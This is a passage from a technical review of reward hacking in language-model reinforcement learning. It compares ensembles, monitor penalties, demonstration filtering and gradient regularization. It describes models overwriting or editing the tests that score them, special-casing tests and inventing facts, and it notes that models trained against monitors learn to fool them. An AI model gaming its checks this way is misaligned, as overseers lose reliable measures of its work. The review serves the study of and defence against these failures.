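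The two studies also differ in what they count as hacks. Coste and colleagues' simulation, like Gao and colleagues' experiments, can't detect any bias that the gold model shares with the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues' main evaluator has a milder version of the same problem, and using PaLM 2 as the evaluator did reveal more overoptimization.

### Shared errors and panels of judges

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can help when errors are correlated. If each of J scorers has error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

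σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

At ρ = 0.5, using five scorers reduces the variance of the mean's error to 0.6σ², and adding more scorers with the same correlation cannot bring it below 0.5σ². For best-of-n, Afrin and Shihab give an upper bound on how much the ensemble overrates its chosen response, assuming large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution. The bound is proportional to the standard deviation of the mean's error, so at ρ = 0.5 it is about 23 percent lower with five scorers than with one.

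Disagreement between reward models can't reveal the part of the error they all share. If every model gives long answers the same high score, those answers may really be better, or the models may all overrate them by the same amount. Developers need outside evidence, such as human checks or an exact checker, to tell which is true.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments with real models, four scorers were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned scorer, and they prove that independent noise in such a reference is indistinguishable from an error that all the scorers share.

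*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more favourable result. It proves a rate at which adding reward models improves the guarantee on gold reward. The proof depends on the distance between the combined reward and the gold reward on the base model's responses. Averaging reduces the part of that distance that comes from independent errors, but does not reduce any error the reward models share.

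*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a panel of judges from different developers to train a Qwen model on grade-school mathematics problems. Such judges might share fewer errors than copies of one model. Four language models assessed each solution, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to the word "Yes". Three were fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and the fourth was the Qwen model itself. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

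Averaging log-probabilities is already fairly conservative. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average log-probability is −1.16, which is worse than the −0.51 from four judges at 0.6. A solution that only some of the judges rate highly therefore scores badly, so the hacks that came to dominate probably received high ratings from most of the panel. However, this was only one panel, and one of its judges was the model being trained.

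Afrin and Shihab found a small benefit from combining judges in a test with an exact checker. Five judges chose among up to 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, and the researchers compared every possible panel on 120 test problems. The full panel picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, with a 95 percent interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points. No other rule for combining scores, including taking the worst case and penalizing uncertainty, was reliably better than the mean. The model that wrote the solutions was tiny and solved only 3 percent of the problems, which left little room for a better rule to improve the results.

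### What an ensemble costs

By a common rule of thumb, running a model over text takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training on the text takes about six. For a policy with P parameters, writing a response, computing its probability under the reference model and updating the policy therefore take roughly 10P operations per token. One reward model of the same size adds 2P and five add 10P, so using five instead of one increases the computation in a training step from 12P to 20P, or by about two-thirds. Small reward models add much less computation. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with 44-million-parameter reward models, scoring with all five would take at most about 3 percent as much computation as the rest of the step.

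*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids the extra scoring by averaging the weights of M reward models into one network. It fine-tunes the models from a shared pretrained network with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates, and in some versions from different checkpoints of the supervised model. Averaging works because the shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned weights close enough that a network partway between two of them is at least as accurate as the two are on average. Training still takes M fine-tuning runs. Averaging checkpoints from a single run takes less compute but gave lower accuracy.

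A policy trained with WARM won 79.4 percent of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, by an automated measure of preference. This result does not show that WARM beats an ordinary ensemble of the same size. Averaging more reward models also delayed the fall in the control reward, but the main chart of training runs includes an ordinary ensemble of only two models, while WARM goes up to ten.

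Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging scores gives no protection against wrong labels, because each member memorizes them, whereas averaging weights keeps mainly what the runs have in common. Coste and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles helped more when some labels were wrong, but they measured gold reward after optimization, not memorization. WARM, the weight-averaging method, produces only one score, so there is no disagreement between members to penalize. It also cannot merge separately pretrained networks, which made the most effective ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

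Another way to reduce computation is to train several output layers, or heads, on one shared network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter network reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models. The shared network needed one pass over the data, while each separate model had three, so training took about a ninth of the computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share a network and differ only in small trainable add-ons called LoRA adapters. It notes that ensembles still often require extra computation for training or scoring.

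| Scorer | Training | Scoring | Can penalize disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1 fine-tuning run | 1 pass | No |
| Five members, shared pretraining | 5 fine-tuning runs | 5 passes | Yes |
| Five members, different pretraining | 5 pretraining and 5 fine-tuning runs | 5 passes | Yes |
| WARM with five members | 5 fine-tuning runs | 1 pass | No |
| Five heads on one network | About 1 fine-tuning run | About 1 pass | Yes |

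Five separate fine-tuning runs are simple to set up, but they take a lot of compute for a baseline once the reward model is as large as the policy.

### A larger reward model or more labels

A developer with enough compute to train five reward models could train one larger model instead. Coste and colleagues object that this requires a larger pretrained network, which is expensive to create. That matters less when the developer already has access to pretrained models in several sizes. Coste and colleagues also found that ensembles still helped with larger reward models, but they did not compare an ensemble with a single larger model at equal compute.

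Eisenstein and colleagues' results allow such a comparison. All ensembles in the table use the mean. The reinforcement learning columns show the evaluator's reward at each scorer's best β, and the best-of-n columns show the win rate against the starting model.

| Scorer | Total parameters | Summaries, RL | Dialogue, RL | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 220 million, different pretraining | 1.1 billion | −0.34 | 1.75 | 72.1% | 75.2% |
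| One of 770 million | 0.77 billion | 1.51 | 1.83 | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Five of 770 million, shared pretraining | 3.85 billion | 1.66 | 2.20 | 81.4% | 77.6% |
| Five of 770 million, different pretraining | 3.85 billion | 2.04 | 2.29 | 85.0% | 79.2% |
| One of 3 billion | 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.32 | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The single 3-billion-parameter model beat an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with shared pretraining in all four columns, sometimes by small margins, even though it had fewer parameters in total. It did slightly better than five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining in two columns and worse in the other two. At the smaller scale, one 770-million-parameter model beat five 220-million-parameter models in every column, even though the five had different pretraining. A paper that proposes an ensemble of fine-tuned copies should therefore include one larger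 reward model among its baselines. These are old models, and the evaluator was a larger network of the same kind, which may have favoured the larger reward models.

Collecting more preference labels is harder to compare with using an ensemble, because labels take raters' time and an ensemble takes computation. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped as the training set grew, but did not compare the two on a common scale. Ensembles may not help in choosing which responses to label. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by the ensemble's disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

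New labels can also correct an error that every member shares. If all five reward models overrate lists, a sixth trained on the same data will probably overrate them too. Adding labeled comparisons between poor lists and good paragraphs would train all the models against this error.

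## Filtering and penalizing flagged episodes in controlled environments

Running five copies of a test suite is no safer than running one if a response can overwrite the tests that score it. The remaining simple measures act on individual episodes. Developers can drop the episodes that a monitor flags, lower their reward, or remove hacked examples from the data that the model imitates before reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested all three in small environments where an exact checker labels every hack. The measures work well when whoever builds the monitor or filter already knows the exploit, but much less reliably otherwise.

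### One group of responses under both treatments

*Steering RL Training* gives a reward of 3.5 to code that compiles and passes the tests, and 0.5 to code that compiles but fails them. Suppose the model writes 16 responses to one problem. Four are correct, though one of them also defines its own run_tests() unnecessarily. Four are wrong but pass because they replace run_tests(). Eight are wrong and leave the tests alone. The post penalizes a flagged hack by 3.0, the reward for correctness, so the hack earns 0.5, the same as a wrong response that leaves the tests alone.

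The table shows how far each response's reward lies above or below the group average.

| Response | Number | No countermeasure | Screening | Flag penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaves the tests alone | 3 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +2.25 |
| Correct, also overwrites the tests | 1 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +2.25 |
| Hack | 4 | +1.5 | dropped | −0.75 |
| Wrong, leaves the tests alone | 8 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.75 |
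| Total over the five that overwrite | 5 | +7.5 | +2.0 | −0.75 |

Screening stops the update from reinforcing the hacks directly. But the one overwriting response left in the group is correct, so the update still makes overwriting more likely, and a model that routinely overwrites the tests will pass with wrong answers too. The penalty keeps the four hacks in the group, where together they outweigh the correct overwriting response. A penalty of this size discourages overwriting whenever the overwriting responses are correct less often than the group as a whole, and here one in five of them is correct, compared with one in four for the group.

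The training runs showed the same difference. With a perfect monitor, attempts to overwrite the tests grew under screening, and in some runs hacks slowly increased too. Runs with the penalty had few or no such increases, which is probably why screening ended at a hack rate of 0.9 percent and the penalty at about zero.

With a perfect monitor, a penalty of 3.0 also gives hacks exactly the same reward as wrong answers, so the model is in effect training on the true reward. That arm's result is therefore close to the best a penalty of this size could achieve, and we can learn little from it about a monitor that makes mistakes.

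### Monitors that make mistakes

For the post, Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda trained on 992 LeetCode problems and tested on 113 others, with three seeds per arm. To find out how accurate a monitor has to be, they simulated monitors with 90 and 70 percent accuracy by randomly flipping some of the perfect monitor's labels.

With the 90 percent monitor, one of the three penalized runs learned to hack, and the average hack rate was 15 percent. The post's explanation is that a hack still earns more on average than a wrong answer, so training favours hacks over wrong answers. If the monitor catches 90 percent of hacks, a hack earns an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a wrong answer.

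The monitor also flags 10 percent of honest responses. An honest attempt at a problem that the model solves with probability s therefore earns an average reward of 0.2 + 3s, and hacking earns more whenever s is below 20 percent. For a monitor with accuracy a, the two earn the same when s = 2(1 − a). Before training, the model solved about 20 percent of the training problems, so even with the 90 percent accurate monitor, hacking earned more on average on many of the harder ones. Raising the penalty to 4.0, as the post suggests, would make hacking earn less than an honest attempt even on problems the model never solves, but it would also penalize falsely flagged honest responses more heavily.

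For the 70 percent monitor, the break-even solve rate is 60 percent, so by this calculation the penalty should have failed badly. But none of the three runs with this monitor ended with a hack rate above 20 percent. Perhaps 200 steps were too few for the model to learn that hacking earned more reward, or the three seeds were lucky.

Wong and colleagues also tested two monitors that developers could build in practice. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, trained on responses from models that had already learned to hack. It was only about 80 percent accurate during training, but none of the three runs that used it with a penalty learned to hack. One of the three runs that used it with screening did. The other monitor was a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose accuracy fell to about 50 percent during training. It still caught roughly 85 to 95 percent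 of the hacks, and the penalty still protected against hacking, but two of the three runs with screening hacked. With the judge, both the penalty and screening reduced coding accuracy considerably because it flagged so much honest work.

False flags are a particular problem for screening because they shrink the batch. In one run with the probe, the monitor eventually discarded more than half of the responses. Most of the remaining responses were wrong and received little reward, so the few hacks the monitor missed dominated the update. A run with the judge failed similarly as the model's responses grew to over 1,000 tokens, because the judge was much less accurate on long responses.

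### Fifteen runs on each side

Most runs either stayed free of hacking or jumped to a hack rate of 40 to 60 percent. Across the five monitors and three seeds, hacking rose above 20 percent in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. The post concludes that penalties are better at preventing hacking, but this difference is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.33). The case for penalties is stronger with a perfect monitor, because the researchers saw the overwriting habit grow under screening in that setting.

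At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the coding problems than models trained with a penalty (p = 0.03). GRPO gives one score to a whole response, so a mistaken penalty counts against every part of it, including correct code. Neither method was better on both hack rate and accuracy, so both are worth including as baselines.

Both perfect-monitor arms beat the exploit-free run on coding accuracy, but this result also calls for caution. The researchers averaged each problem's scores over three seeds and ten samples, then compared the arms problem by problem. The resulting p-value, below 0.01, is good evidence that these models did better on problems of this kind, but it does not account for how much the result might change with new seeds. The prompts differed too, because the exploit-free prompt did not mention a test function.

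Inoculation prompting gave the most varied results. The researchers added a system prompt during training that asked the model to pass the tests at any cost or to look for loopholes, then removed it for the evaluation. In some runs the final hack rate was low, while in others the model learned the exploit almost completely. The prompt that protected best described the loophole in detail and reduced coding accuracy the most. With results this scattered, three runs per prompt are too few to rank the prompts or to settle whether the method beats a penalty.

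### The missing baselines

The December post does not mention varying the strength of a KL penalty or stopping training early. Its successor, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, gives a KL coefficient of β = 0.001. The researchers tuned the training settings once, for coding performance, then kept them fixed for every environment and intervention. They searched the monitor settings much more widely, trying three penalty weights, three flagging thresholds and three ways of applying a flag. The experiments therefore compare ways of using a monitor, but they can't show whether developers need one.

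In theory, a strong KL penalty could work well here. The model almost never overwrote the tests before training, and the KL optimum preserves the original odds between a hack and a correct answer with equal rewards. Suppose that 0.09 percent of initial responses to every problem are hacks, the measured rate of hacks and attempted hacks combined. With β = 1 and this environment's rewards, the optimum multiplies the odds of a passing response against a failing one by e³, or about 20. If the model initially solves a problem 20 percent of the time, it would then answer correctly 83 percent of the time and hack 0.4 percent of the time. If it initially never solves the problem, it would hack 1.8 percent of the time.

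The penalty's strength matters a great deal, though. At β = 0.3, the hack rate on an unsolvable problem would be about 95 percent, so someone who tried only weak penalties would conclude that they don't work. Real training also departs from the optimum, and a penalty strong enough to curb hacking might keep the model from learning to program better. The code for these experiments divides rewards by their spread within the group, so the equivalent β there would be different. This calculation doesn't replace an experiment, but it makes a tuned KL penalty a serious competitor.

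Early stopping would need even less work. In the December runs, the model took about 80 to 100 steps to find the exploit. A checkpoint from shortly before then would have had a hack rate near zero, and the only unknown is how much coding the model had learned by then. Testing the KL penalty at four strengths with three seeds each would take 12 runs. At about $60 each, the post's figure for its more expensive runs, these would cost about $720. The code is public, and an outside user reports on the project's Manifund page that it replicates.

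### New environments and changed conclusions

The project led to two workshop papers in 2026. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, at an ICLR workshop, added the medical conversation environment. It describes the best interventions as comparable to training without the exploit, whereas the December finding was that some did better.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* began as an ICML workshop paper. The later version added a third environment, in which the model writes short biographies. It also raised the number of seeds from three to ten and doubled the coding runs to 400 steps.

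In the medical environment, each question ends with a diagnosis suggested by the patient, which is wrong half the time. An answer that agrees with the physician's earns 1.0, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient's earns 0.5. Agreeing with a wrong suggestion never earns the highest reward, but the model still learns to do it. In the biography environment, the proxy reward counts detail twice as heavily as factual accuracy, and the model learns to invent facts. Without a monitor, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 and the accuracy score fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

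The biography environment has a weakness as a test of reward hacking because the hacking models scored higher on its measure of true performance. That measure is the sum of detail, accuracy and writing quality, minus a penalty for overly simple prose. The hacking models scored 1.46, while the models trained with the normal weights could have scored at most 1.40, the sum of their three components before the penalty. Readers therefore need the separate scores to see that anything went wrong.

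The most important change is that penalties from practical monitors no longer reliably prevented hacking. In December, none of the six runs penalized by the probe or the judge learned to hack, but in the larger study most of the coding runs with these penalties did. Part of the difference may come from the longer training and extra seeds, but the monitors also had less information about the exploit. The December probe was trained on examples of it, and the judge's instructions listed overwriting the evaluation function among the things to look for. The later probe was trained to detect deception on unrelated datasets, and caught only 51 percent of hacks on a test set from the coding environment. The later judge received a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the loophole.

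A probe trained on hacks from this environment did work again in the later study. No run hacked on the three seeds that had supplied the probe's training examples, and the probe also suppressed hacking on seven new seeds. The December result therefore seems to hold for exploits that developers have already seen and collected examples of. The later study's evidence is much less encouraging for exploits they haven't seen.

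Training against a monitor can also degrade it, because the model learns to produce responses that the monitor misjudges. Partly for this reason, the November 2026 version of the paper recommends screening when the monitor is a probe, whereas the December post favoured penalties. Screening did not affect how well judges worked.

The larger study also varied the strength of the penalty. Penalties at half the correctness reward did not reduce hacking. At twice the correctness reward, with a penalty that rose with the monitor's score, 40 percent of runs collapsed and gave only wrong answers. Any comparison with a flag penalty should therefore include several penalty strengths.

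Improved monitors did better in the new environments. The researchers lowered the flagging threshold, switched to easier problems, and either used a stronger judge or screened with the probe.

| Environment and monitor | Change in hack rate against no monitor, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical, improved probe | −22.4 |
| Medical, improved judge | −23.2 |
| Biography, improved probe | −9 |
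| Biography, improved judge | −86.2 |

The abstract for the ICML workshop claimed that hacking fell from between 70 and 100 percent to zero. The November version claims only that some interventions brought hacking down to its level before training, which fits these results better, since the biography probe hardly helped. It also states that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance. The medical results with the improved judge seem to be an exception, because hacking fell to the level of the exploit-free runs with no loss of performance.

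### Easier problems and more clean tasks

For a learned reward model, more training data means more preference labels. When the reward comes from tests, more training data can mean more tasks on which the model being trained can earn reward without hacking.

The November paper has some evidence that easier problems reduce hacking. Before training, the model solved an average of 20 percent of the standard coding problems and 49 percent of an easier set. Of the unmonitored runs, 60 percent learned to hack on the easier set, compared with 100 percent on the standard set. With ten seeds per set, the difference had a p-value of about 0.09. The evidence for a delay is stronger, with hacking starting about 70 steps later on the easier set (p < 0.001). Extending those runs to 800 steps changed the results very little, so the easier problems seem to have done more than delay hacking.

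The way GRPO scores a group helps explain this. Suppose one response in 16 is a hack and the rest fail. After dividing by the spread of rewards, as these experiments do, the hack scores 3.9 above the group average. If eight of the other 15 are correct, the hack scores only 0.9 above average, because the correct answers raise the average. The update still reinforces the hack, but far less strongly, and it reinforces each correct answer as much as the hack.

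Both sets contained 992 problems, all with the loophole open, so the experiment tested the effect of easier tasks, not of more tasks or secure tests. Easier problems did not help in every case, and substituting easier subjects in the biography probe made hacking slightly worse.

Mixing in tasks with secure tests could be a stronger baseline. On those tasks, a wrong answer would still fail if the model replaced run_tests(), so training would not reinforce the habit. An exploit that works on only some coding tasks might then become rarer during training. This happened in Li and colleagues' multiplication task with wrong answers that were accepted on a single problem. The experiment would need two control runs, one with only the original tasks and one that adds the same number of tasks with the loophole left open, to separate the effect of secure tests from that of extra data.

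### Removing hacks from the demonstrations

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code*, from March 2026, tests what happens when a few of those solutions are hacks. The model has to combine several given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returns two files, one with its expression and one with the test that checks it, so it can also pass by editing the test.

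The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2 percent of these had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did without being asked when it could not find an answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to hack when it went straight into reinforcement learning. When it was first fine-tuned on the o4-mini solutions, it learned the exploit within 100 steps. It ended up hacking in 96.3 percent of its responses when it always chose the most likely next token, and in 85.0 percent with ordinary sampling.

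The demonstrations also seem to have taught this model a particular exploit, since nearly all of its hacks rewrote the test file. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack without demonstrations, never modified the test file and changed the target number instead.

When the researchers removed the hacked solutions before fine-tuning and then ran the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero. The true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any arm. The table compares the arms and the information each one required.

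| Arm | Hack rate | True reward | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the demonstrations | Near zero | About 0.78 | A check of each demonstration, once |
| Flag penalty | Below 20% | Kept improving | A check of every training episode for edited files |
| Mild warning in the prompt | Below 20% | About 0.40 | Knowledge of the exploit |
| Strict warning in the prompt | Below 20% | Fell to zero | Knowledge of the exploit |
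| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered | Knowledge of the exploit |

The researchers do not establish why the warnings in the prompt did so much damage to true performance.

Inoculation prompting looks more effective here than in the test-overwriting environment. The model hacked almost every time when the prompt asked it to cheat, and almost never when the request was removed. The training prompt explained exactly how to override the test, and the most protective prompt in the December experiments also spelled out the loophole. A precise description may help the model associate the exploit with the prompt. However, developers can only write such a description if they already know the exploit, in which case they could also fix the test or penalize edits to the file.

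The flag penalty was 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, subtracted from a reward of 1. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more, but even the largest left a flagged hack with a reward of 0.25, while a failed attempt got nothing. Hacking therefore remained the better choice on any problem that the model solved less than a quarter of the time.

A penalty of 1 would have removed that incentive. *Countdown-Code* leaves this setting out as too expensive, because it describes it as direct training on the true reward, which needs an exact checker for every episode. But the simple file comparison that detects every hack in this environment would be enough to apply this penalty and to filter the demonstrations.

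Each arm's result comes from a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which learned to hack only after seeing demonstrations. Two of the eight models in the study, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, found exploits during reinforcement learning without any demonstrations, so filtering could not have protected them. No arm applies a penalty to a model trained on filtered data, although developers could easily use both, and none tests a stronger KL penalty or early stopping. The published settings omit the KL coefficient and the number of seeds.

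It is also unclear how thorough the filter has to be. A filter that catches 90 percent of the hacks would leave about 19 among the 15,599 solutions, or 0.12 percent, and nobody has tested a level that low. In a separate experiment with 2,000 demonstrations, three small models learned to hack more slowly, and usually hacked less, when 5 percent of the demonstrations were hacks than when 10 or 20 percent were. This suggests that an imperfect filter would still help, at least in small models.

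### Does the protection carry over to other exploits?

The researchers also tested the penalized model on ordinary coding problems, which gives a rare result on something close to a held-out exploit. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, models trained on the number puzzles tended to write code that recognized the visible tests and returned memorized answers. The penalty reduced this behaviour too, even though it had covered only edited files.

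As the penalty grew, the HumanEval hack rate dropped from 0.38 to 0.15, and the rate on LeetCode problems dropped from 0.14 to 0.03. The hack rate is the share of solutions passing the visible tests that GPT-5 nano judged to be hacks. The HumanEval rate was 0.03 before any of this training, so the penalty removed much but not all of the increase. GPT-5 nano agreed with human labels on 86 percent of the HumanEval solutions from the unpenalized version of this model, so some of the remaining hacks may be ordinary mistakes. *Countdown-Code* doesn't report these rates for the filtered model, even though that model did best on the original task.

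### When filtered data still teaches hacking

In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found that a model can learn to hack from data that contains no hacks. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one visible test was wrong, so a solution could pass every test only by treating that case specially. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it special-cased the wrong test in 28 percent of its responses. The researchers then drew ten responses per problem, selected ones without hacks, and used a judge and manual checks to remove any remaining hacks, which left 146 examples.

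They fine-tuned the model on these examples with and without the prompt that encouraged hacking. The model hacked less after training with the prompt, but more after training on the same responses without it, even though every final answer was honest. The increase was nearly as large as the one from training only on hacks with the prompt included.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32 percent included a stated intention to pass them, and 20 percent included a remark that one was wrong. Such reasoning is a natural response to the hacking prompt, but training without the prompt teaches the model to reason that way about an ordinary problem. Screening has a similar weakness in the test-overwriting environment, where it removes the hacks but keeps correct responses that overwrite the tests for no reason.

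The result also depends on the model's initial hack rate. The same data made GPT-4o hack more but reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high hack rates. In every model, dropping the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it, so the effect can't come entirely from hidden signals that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up from its own text.

These findings are compatible with the success of filtering in *Countdown-Code*, where o4-mini wrote its solutions under the same ordinary prompt that the researchers later used for training, so nothing had pushed its reasoning towards cheating. This matches the version of Azarbal and colleagues' experiment in which the prompt stayed the same and hacking fell. Because o4-mini tended to cheat only when it could not find an answer, removing its hacks probably also removed most of its reasoning about cheating.

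The two studies also tested their models at different stages of training. Azarbal and colleagues tested theirs right after fine-tuning, while *Countdown-Code* tested its model after a long run of reinforcement learning in which honest solutions still earned reward. The effect Azarbal and colleagues found might fade under such training, or the hacking-related reasoning might lead the model to an exploit sooner.

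Two experiments would help settle the question. The first would generate the Countdown demonstrations under a prompt that encourages cheating, remove the hacks, drop the prompt and then run the same reinforcement learning. If hacking returned, the change of prompt would be responsible. The second would repeat Azarbal and colleagues' fine-tuning on the final answers alone, to test whether the effect comes from the reasoning. Until someone runs these experiments, researchers who use filtered data as a baseline should generate it with the same prompt they use in training, and check the reasoning as well as the answers for hacks.

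## New methods for learned reward models and the baselines they faced

Filters and penalties work best when someone already knows the exploit, but nobody has a list of the errors in a learned reward model. Researchers have therefore tried changing the reward model, the reward it gives or the way the policy learns from it. The methods below, from 2024 to 2026, are a sample chosen because they intervene at different points. Of these, gradient regularization had the comparison that came closest to tuning the method and its baselines equally.

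### Why a steep reward is suspicious

Johannes Ackermann and colleagues presented *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* at ICML 2026. Their premise is that reward hacks tend to occur at sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to an answer changes its score a lot. If adding a few brackets to an answer raises its score from 1 to 5, the new score is probably wrong, because the answer itself has hardly changed.

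They turn this into a bound on the reward model's training loss. Assume that two responses at most a distance δ apart differ in true reward by at most Lδ. Call such a pair sharp if the reward model separates it by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. If the policy produces a sharp pair with probability P, the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses exceeds that of the true reward by at least

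2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P.

With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10 percent, the excess is at least 0.02, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.693. A policy that avoids sharp pairs avoids this part of the error.

The proof treats a response as a point in a continuous space with normally distributed noise, whereas text has no obvious measure of distance. It also covers only sharp errors. A preference for flat regions might do nothing to avoid broad errors, such as a reward model giving every list an extra point. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but incorrect peaks, though they have not seen this happen. The conference page lists the work under a stronger title, *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

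The method subtracts a penalty for steepness from the average proxy reward J. As implemented, training maximizes

J(φ) − (γ/2) · ‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where φ stands for the policy's weights, ∇J is the gradient and γ sets the strength. A slope ten times as steep costs a hundred times as much. At the exact top of any peak the slope is zero, so the penalty has to do most of its work on the way up.

Differentiating this penalty exactly would require second derivatives, so the researchers use a finite difference. They compute the gradient g₁ of the training loss on a batch of responses. Then they shift the weights by ε·g₁, a small step that makes the loss worse, and compute a second gradient g₂ on the same responses. Finally they restore the weights and update them using

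g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/ε.

They set ε to 0.001. In their mathematics experiments, γ was also 0.001, so the formula reduces to g₂, the gradient after a small step in the wrong direction. The extra gradient adds little time, because generating text takes much longer than updating the weights. In one experiment, generating the responses took 7.4 seconds per step, and the extra gradient raised the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

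### Reference resets and the sweep of β

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the idea indirectly with reference resets, which replace the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy, usually every 200 steps. After each reset the gradient jumped and then shrank. As it shrank, the policy's optimum became flatter and the reward model's loss on the policy's responses fell. These changes are only correlated, but they fit the theory.

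The models summarized Reddit posts, and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model scored the summaries. Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 percent for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 68.5 to 76.4 percent for a larger one. They also raised it for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters (54.1 to 70.2 percent) but not for one with 1.5 billion (82.5 to 82.0 percent).

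For the smaller Pythia model, the researchers tried six values of the KL penalty weight β without resets, from 0.03 to 0.08, and five with resets, from 0.2 to 0.4. They claim in a caption that resets beat "all possible weights" of the penalty, but the six values span less than a factor of three. In a better test, they kept the original reference model and weakened the penalty in steps, to β/2, then β/3 and so on. In theory, this schedule has the same optimum as resets at every stage. It clearly beat a constant β but did not match resets, so resets seem to do more than loosen the penalty over time.

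### Gradient regularization against a KL penalty

The main comparison used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for chat models. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced human raters in supplying the comparisons for the reward model. The policies were Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The table gives percentage win rates against reference responses and the number of penalty strengths listed for each size.

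| Training | Strengths listed (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularization | None | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 5, 5, 2 | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 3, 3, 3 | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 3, 3, 1 | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

All the trained policies used early stopping based on the win rate in training, so the run without regularization effectively tests early stopping alone. Adding a KL penalty improved on that run by 4 to 9 points, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty gained no more gold reward than stopping sooner. The two baselines are therefore not always interchangeable.

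Gradient regularization led the KL penalty by 1.6 points at the two smaller sizes and by 6.4 at the largest. At the largest size, the researchers list one strength for gradient regularization (γ) and two for the KL penalty (β), so a wider search can't explain the lead. Still, two values are few for tuning a baseline, and neither was above 0.1. The comparison is better at 1.5 billion parameters, where the best β, 0.1, fell inside the searched range of 0.03 to 0.15 and the researchers tuned the learning rate for each method. However, an appendix gives the best γ at that size as 0.03, which is not among the listed values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Either the search over γ was wider than listed or one of the entries is wrong.

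At 1.5 billion parameters, the whole pipeline was run three times, including the starting model, the reward model and the tuning. The KL penalty scored 25.1, 27.6 and 38.5 percent, and gradient regularization scored 28.3, 29.2 and 40.2 percent. The main results show the middle run. Gradient regularization scored higher in all three runs, by an average of 2.2 points, with a p-value of about 0.05 in a paired t-test. In the third run, resets scored higher than both, at 42.4 percent.

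GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the preferences and gave the final scores. It apparently also determined when to stop training, judging by the paper's definition of win rate. Every method had the same access to it, so the setup does not favour gradient regularization by design. But a policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4.1 Nano's biases would score higher, and a second judge could have detected this.

In an ablation on the summarization task with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, gradient regularization reached 58.4 percent at the best of four strengths, compared with 62.2 percent for the tuned KL penalty and 78.1 percent for resets. The ablation does not label its metric or give the number of training steps, so the figures may not be comparable. If they are, gradient regularization's lead on AlpacaFarm does not carry over to summarization.

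### An untuned KL penalty on mathematics problems

The researchers also trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using two kinds of reward. One came from an exact check of the answer, with bonuses for correct formatting. The other replaced the check with a score from a small judge model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the correct answer. The table shows percent accuracy on the test problems, averaged over three seeds for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy.

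| Reward and policy size | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check, 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Exact check, 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge model, 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
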